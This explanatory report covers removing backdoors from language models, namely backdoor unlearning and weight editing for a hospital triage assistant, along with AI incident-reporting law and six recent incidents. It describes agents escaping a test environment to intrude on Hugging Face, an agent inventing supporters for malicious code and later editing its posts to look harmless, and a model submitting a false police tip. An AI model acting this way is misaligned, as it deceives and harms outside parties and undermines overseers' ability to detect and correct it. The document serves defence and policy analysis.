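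Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still considers ordinary safety fine-tuning unreliable, but reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. In that method, an adversary disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, so there is no need to search for the right prompt, and the model learns to behave properly despite the disturbance.

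Another approach is to plant a second, known backdoor and train it away, in the hope that the unknown one disappears with it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training on data aimed at one backdoor could remove others from the same model, apparently because the model learned to ignore triggers in general. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tried this against three unknown backdoors at once and sharply reduced the success of all three. Success fell to almost zero for a trigger made of several scattered parts. But the defender in those tests had added the dummy backdoor during the original training, so the hospital would have needed to add one before the incident.

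Huang and colleagues tested the approach on models that, like the hospital's, already had a backdoor. They used a tool-calling agent with 8 billion weights. Triggers such as place names, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style could make the agent delete a file or transfer money. The researchers planted a second backdoor, then trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. The table shows how often the original backdoor disappeared. The researchers classed it as erased in the first and fourth rows, and it worked less than 5% of the time in the others.

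| Situation | Original backdoor gone |
|---|---|
| One unknown backdoor, after planting the second | About 56% |
| Then training the agent to do the user's task without mentioning the second trigger | 21 of 22 |
| Or training it to point out the second trigger and decline the harmful action | 14 of 18 |
| Two to four unknown backdoors, after planting another | 28 of 78 |
| Then training the planted one away | 19 of 21 |
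| Two to four backdoors, after training away one whose trigger the defender knows | 52 of the 60 others |

Planting a second backdoor and stopping there would be a mistake, because in some runs the original trigger survived and set off the second backdoor's action. Finishing the procedure worked much better, but the second row covers only 22 runs, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 20%. The full procedure also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points and required two extra rounds of training.

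Traces of the original trigger remained in the agent's activations even after the agent stopped acting on it. Nobody knows whether later training could revive the behaviour. The planted backdoors had no special features to help them survive, but Huang and colleagues cite other researchers who have designed backdoors to persist through repeated fine-tuning.

### Editing the weights

Once the hospital knows the trigger, it has a more precise option. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove a backdoor by changing the model's weights without further training. They compare the model's average activations when it answers prompts with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction, b, associated with the backdoor, and they edit the weights so that the edited layers no longer output anything along b.

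Doing only this made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because b overlapped with the directions that the model uses to refuse them. The method therefore protects four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R. It takes the part of b that lies outside them, u = b − R(Rᵀb), and replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / (uᵀu)

Since bᵀu equals uᵀu, the new matrix gives bᵀW′ = 0, so it writes nothing along the backdoor direction. Since Rᵀu is zero, RᵀW′ equals RᵀW, so its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. Edits to early layers still disturb later ones, so the researchers edit the layers in order, correcting the drift as they go.

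Kim and colleagues report the lowest average attack success among the defences they compared, including 0% for attacks that inserted malicious code, with little change to the models' abilities. The paper is still under peer review. The triage assistant would need different protected directions, because the backdoor probably overlaps with whatever the assistant uses to recognise a genuinely routine case. Removing the backdoor carelessly could make every patient look urgent to the assistant. The edit also targets only the trigger the engineer has found.

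Since the hospital has the downloaded model and its own letters, retraining is the better choice. Meanwhile, the hospital could run version 8 for a few days, with nurses reading every letter about suspected cancer. Further training or an edit would make sense mainly if the backdoor were in the download itself and the hospital could not switch to another model.

### Conditions for restarting

Practice 7 of the federal guidance sets conditions for resuming work. National Law Review lists what developers should rebuild from verified baselines: the weights, the software around the model, the packaged copies of it that run on each server, and the tool settings. For the hospital, that means reinstalling the serving software as well as the weights, because an intruder who reached the training store may have reached the server too. The hospital also has to close the original gap, which was the clerk's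 access to labels, and issue new credentials.

Before the restart, the engineer confirms that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and stop switch all work. Developers should also check that the new safeguards would have blocked or detected the agent's actions during the incident. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* gives the example of replaying those actions to test this.

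Running the four letters through the retrained assistant tests only the new weights, so the engineer should also resubmit the 300 altered labels to the training store and confirm that a new check against the consultants' records rejects them. Then she should run the old, backdoored version in a sealed copy of the system and time the alarms. The recorder's saved tool calls will help, because the old version may not repeat its mistakes on demand. She should also try a different trigger phrase, because a filter that blocks only the Thursday line would pass the original test but miss an attack that uses another phrase.

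For incidents during training, the guidance also requires "training-safe recovery", which means the repair must not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. The *Sleeper Agents* result suggests that if the hospital trained the faulty assistant on the correct answers to the four letters, the assistant might learn to handle those letters properly but keep the backdoor for others. The hospital therefore cannot use the same letters to test whether the repair worked.

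Finally, the hospital records its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted. The record might state that nobody has ruled out a second trigger or a backdoor in the downloaded model, and that nurses will read every letter about suspected cancer for the next three months. A consultant, an engineer and the medical director sign it and set a date to review the nurses' extra checks. If another suspicious letter arrives before then, the next team can start with the possibilities this investigation left open.

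## Reporting duties and how long recent incidents went unnoticed

The hospital has found altered labels, an unexplained login and patients whose appointments may have come too late, and it now has to tell people outside the hospital. EU data-protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the national authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Unauthorised alteration counts as a breach, so 300 changed labels on patients' letters would probably qualify, and the 72 hours probably began when the engineer found them.

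Rules written specifically for AI add other deadlines. The table shows where they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | 2 August 2026 on paper; December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
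| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
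| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Practices 8 to 10 of the October 2026 federal guidance | A control incident or near-miss | None fixed | Affected parties, NIST and NSA, and the public | Voluntary since 16 October 2026 |

### What triggers each duty

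Article 73 has two start dates because the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk but not the reporting article itself. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers hardly any systems.

Harm that a system causes indirectly will count, so a late cancer diagnosis after a wrong urgency rating could be a serious incident. The hospital might still have to report it elsewhere. If the assistant is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and injuries must be reported to the device regulator under separate rules with similar deadlines. Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that retrained a faulty model and overwrote the old one before reporting the incident could therefore break the law.

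The code of practice is for companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what the EU calls systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", because the AI Act itself requires this of all such companies. The code gives specific deadlines, in days, for meeting that requirement.

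California sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. Tampering with a frontier model's weights, stealing them or losing control of the model counts only if someone is injured or killed. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The hospital would have no duty under either state law because both apply to the developers of the largest models.

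More US rules may follow. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a federal rule that would require most larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including healthcare, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The rule was under White House review in October and will probably take effect in early 2027. It covers break-ins of every kind, so it would apply to a poisoned model at an American hospital, a case the state AI laws miss. A Senate bill would set the same 72-hour reporting deadline for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

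Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report incidents to the Department of Commerce. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists reportable events, including theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one is hurt. This lower threshold would probably change what the government learns far more than the shorter deadline would.

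### Practices 8 to 10

The reporting rules in the table's AI laws require companies to notify an authority, but not the victim. Practice 8 of the federal guidance asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. National Law Review reports that developers should also give timelines and transcripts to the victims' incident responders.

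Under Practice 9, which covers reporting to government, developers should first meet their legal duties and then voluntarily tell NIST and NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a conventional breach report might describe only the damage to a computer system. Under Practice 10, developers should also make public disclosures, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

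National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't mention legal privilege, and advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where that would keep the results protected. This ordinary advice conflicts with Practice 8, because a victim may need the same transcript that a lawyer wants to keep out of court in order to find an account the agent left behind. The hospital's contract with any company whose agents can reach its systems should specify how soon the company must call the hospital and what it must hand over.

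### Six incidents

People caused the first two incidents in this table, and AI agents caused the other four.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | What exposed it | Stopped | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok | 14 May 2025 | Users | Grok's public replies | Within about a day | Public statement on 15 May |
| Malicious releases of the LiteLLM package | 24 March 2026 | An outside developer | A computer that ran out of memory | Within hours | Public warning the same day |
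| Medicare portal in Australia | 18 June 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September, after 84 days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Activity on its own systems; OpenAI's logs later showed the source | 13 July | 20 July, after 9 days |
| UK AI Security Institute test | July 2026 | The institute | Monitoring of network traffic | Within an hour | GitHub, before the public report of 4 August |
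| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | Testing ended after discovery on 28 September | 7 October, after 81 days |

Grok's users could notice the problem without special tools because they asked about unrelated subjects and got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can now spot an odd instruction in the published prompts, but they can't confirm that those prompts are the ones in use.

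Malicious releases of LiteLLM, a software package that many companies use to connect their programs to language models, collected passwords and keys. The releases also contained a bug that overloaded a developer's machine. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer. Most AI reporting rules would not cover this case because nobody altered a model. A hospital that had installed one of the releases would still have had to rebuild the server and replace every key on it.

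The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from a commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms. OpenAI's agents left their test environment around 9 July and were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's staff found evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 July. They notified Hugging Face on 20 July, after it had reported the intrusion to the FBI. The agents had also used accounts at four other services, so there were other victims to notify.

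The UK AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access and switched off some of the model makers' safeguards to measure the most the agents could do. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to support its request, but the human maintainer refused. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. Infosecurity Magazine did not report whether that hour began with the agent's first action or with the alarm.

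Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of its 122 test runs, and that none caused harm. The institute had removed safeguards, so this 8% rate does not show how often products on sale fail.

The Philadelphia case became public in October. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen websites when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam, so no detective acted on it, and police found no breach of their systems,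 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

It is debatable whether this was a control incident under the federal definition. Claude apparently broke no explicit rule, so the answer depends on whether "do not lie to the police" was an implicit rule. Most people would say it was, but a company reluctant to report could use the doubt to decide that it didn't have to.

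### Which records exposed the incidents

Outsiders noticed first in three of the six cases: Grok's users, the developer whose computer failed, and Hugging Face. They saw the effects on a public website or on their own machines, and had no access to the logs of the AI system or the company responsible.

The operators' logs were more useful for explaining what had happened. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had broken in, but OpenAI had the records that connected the agent to one of OpenAI's own tests. The British case was the only one in which the operator's live monitoring caught the problem first, by detecting an unusual network connection.

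Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that Philadelphia police found the tip in the website's records, and the email in the spam folder, after Anthropic told them about it. They had no reason to look earlier because the tip was a single polite message on a public form. An incident like this may stay hidden until the operator reviews what its own agents did.

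That review needs records the agent cannot change. A second commentary on Mondaq describes how the agent in the British test edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless after a human reviewer challenged it. An investigator who relied on the project's public page would have seen the edited version.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

Legal deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company can take months to notice one and still report on time. The AI laws set deadlines for telling authorities, but we can also use them as a rough standard for judging how quickly the companies told their victims.

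OpenAI told Hugging Face about two days after finding the evidence and nine days after the intrusion began. The two days would meet even New York's 72-hour deadline. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after discovery, which is within California's 15-day deadline but outside Moran's proposed seven days and New York's 72 hours. The 72 days before discovery would not count under any of these rules, but the police called the delay in both detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

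In the Medicare case, whether notification on 10 September would meet a reporting deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. It would meet a 15-day limit if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August, and a 72-hour limit only if it found out on or after 7 September. Either way, the Australian agency was unaware for 84 days that an agent had accessed non-public files.

California's law would probably not have required companies to report most of these incidents, because nobody died or was injured. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better. Under that category, OpenAI would have had five days to report it, although it is unclear how far the duty extends to unreleased models. The Grok incident happened before any of the rules in the table applied.

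Starting the reporting deadline at discovery is fair to a company that could not have known sooner, but it also gives companies an incentive not to look. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring every report to state both when the incident began and when the company discovered it. Regulators could then see which companies regularly take months to notice what their agents have done.

Organisations that are notified late can also lose evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations often keep logs for only 90 days. Under that limit, the Australian agency would have had six days after OpenAI's notice to save its records from 18 June. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, so the companies' logs could have been deleted before they heard about the breaches.

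### Why the real delays may be longer

Six cases with public dates are not a representative sample, and they probably make the delays look shorter than they are because undiscovered incidents are missing. For example, an incident that began in July 2026 and takes a year to discover will not appear in any list until the summer of 2027.

The number of missing cases is also unknown. The security-company co-founder who wrote the TechRadar piece puts the total at more than 80, while four laboratories have disclosed roughly 30. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. These are impressions rather than counts, but the researchers know how much of the agents' activity nobody has reviewed.

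The six cases also can't show whether people or agents are harder to detect. Both compromises by people were conspicuous, but a careful intruder who changed a few training labels would not cause a public scandal within a day. Outsiders may also appear to detect incidents faster than operators only because outsiders notice the conspicuous ones and operators have to find the rest.

### Outside investigations

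When an airliner crashes, international rules require the country where it crashed to open an investigation, so the company involved does not decide whether one takes place. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas and publishes its findings. It cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot use its conclusions on the probable cause as evidence in a claim for damages. The board left the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators freely.

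The nearest equivalent in AI so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own logs, because the messages passed between agents on OpenAI's side.

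METR and Redwood could not compel OpenAI to hand over evidence, and an investigation that depends on a company's cooperation may not happen after a more embarrassing incident. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. Such firms know more about break-ins but may have less experience of working out why a model acted as it did, and an investigation of an agent needs both skills. The company would also still choose and pay the firm.

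Two bills in Congress would create a public investigator. Senator Edward Markey's bill would set up an independent five-member board with subpoena power and require it to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. Critics want the board because companies now largely investigate and report on themselves despite a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

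The second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act of 18 November, would put a board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the board would have no enforcement power and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. Companies might therefore speak to it more openly. But CISA co-wrote the guidance that laboratories now follow and will receive many of their incident reports, so the board might have to investigate its own agency's mistakes. Markey's design is closer to the one that worked in aviation.

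### Learning from near-misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mountain after misreading the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes or accidents. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. People now send in around 100,000 reports a year. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because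 reporting is voluntary, but a single report can reveal a danger nobody had considered.

AI has parts of such a system. Like NASA, NIST, which would receive near-miss reports under Practice 9, is not a regulator. The other recipient is NSA, an intelligence agency, which may deter foreign companies from reporting. The guidance also cannot offer the legal protection that makes pilots willing to report. Companies have some reason to worry about lawsuits, since the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, a case OpenAI calls "completely without merit". Markey's bill would add an anonymised channel through which both individuals and organisations could report near-misses.

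Companies also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The hospital would hear about a weakness this way only if a member passed on the warning.

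A report is useful to others only if they can compare it with their own experience. Eurasia Review proposes recording the task, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained the agent, and the effects. For a compromise, the hospital should add the record that first revealed it. If ten hospitals reported that a nurse had noticed the compromise before any monitor detected it, the other hospitals would know which alarms to improve. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain, so a common format may follow.

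### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The strongest argument for compulsory disclosure is that some victims have no other way to find out about an incident. The Philadelphia police, for example, would not have searched a spam folder for a message from an AI model. If only the company knows about such a case, it has an obvious reason not to disclose it. Under voluntary rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing has had no incidents or is withholding them.

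The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the ability to respond. Its members would have to comply with such mandates, but both warnings are reasonable. In the first three days, the hospital would not know whether it was dealing with an attack or a labelling error. A guess in an official report could mislead others, and the engineer could not search for harmed patients while writing the report. An agency that received thousands of trivial reports might also overlook a serious one.

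Staged reporting answers most of the first objection. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, and Moran's bill would let developers add information later. The forum's second point supports funding people to read the reports and help victims, but it does not justify leaving victims uninformed. The forum also warns that badly written rules could make routine sharing between companies count as formal reporting. Legislators could avoid this by treating near-misses separately.

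Publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would help the next attacker. Notifying the victim and the regulator confidentially, then publishing after the repair, avoids this. The AI Security Institute similarly told GitHub before publishing its report. GitHub then suspended the agent's account, worked with the institute to remove what the agent had left behind, and notified the affected users.

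Aviation rules require airlines to report accidents, and they protect people who voluntarily report near-misses. The same division between mandatory and voluntary reporting would suit AI. When a compromise or an agent's action affects an outside party, the company should have to report it to that party and to an authority within a few days. Near-miss reports should stay voluntary and confidential, because a company that fears punishment for near-misses will probably record fewer of them.

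The first notice can be very short. On 28 September, Anthropic could probably have told the Philadelphia police which form its model had filled in and when. The police needed only that to find the message, and the explanation could have followed nine days later.
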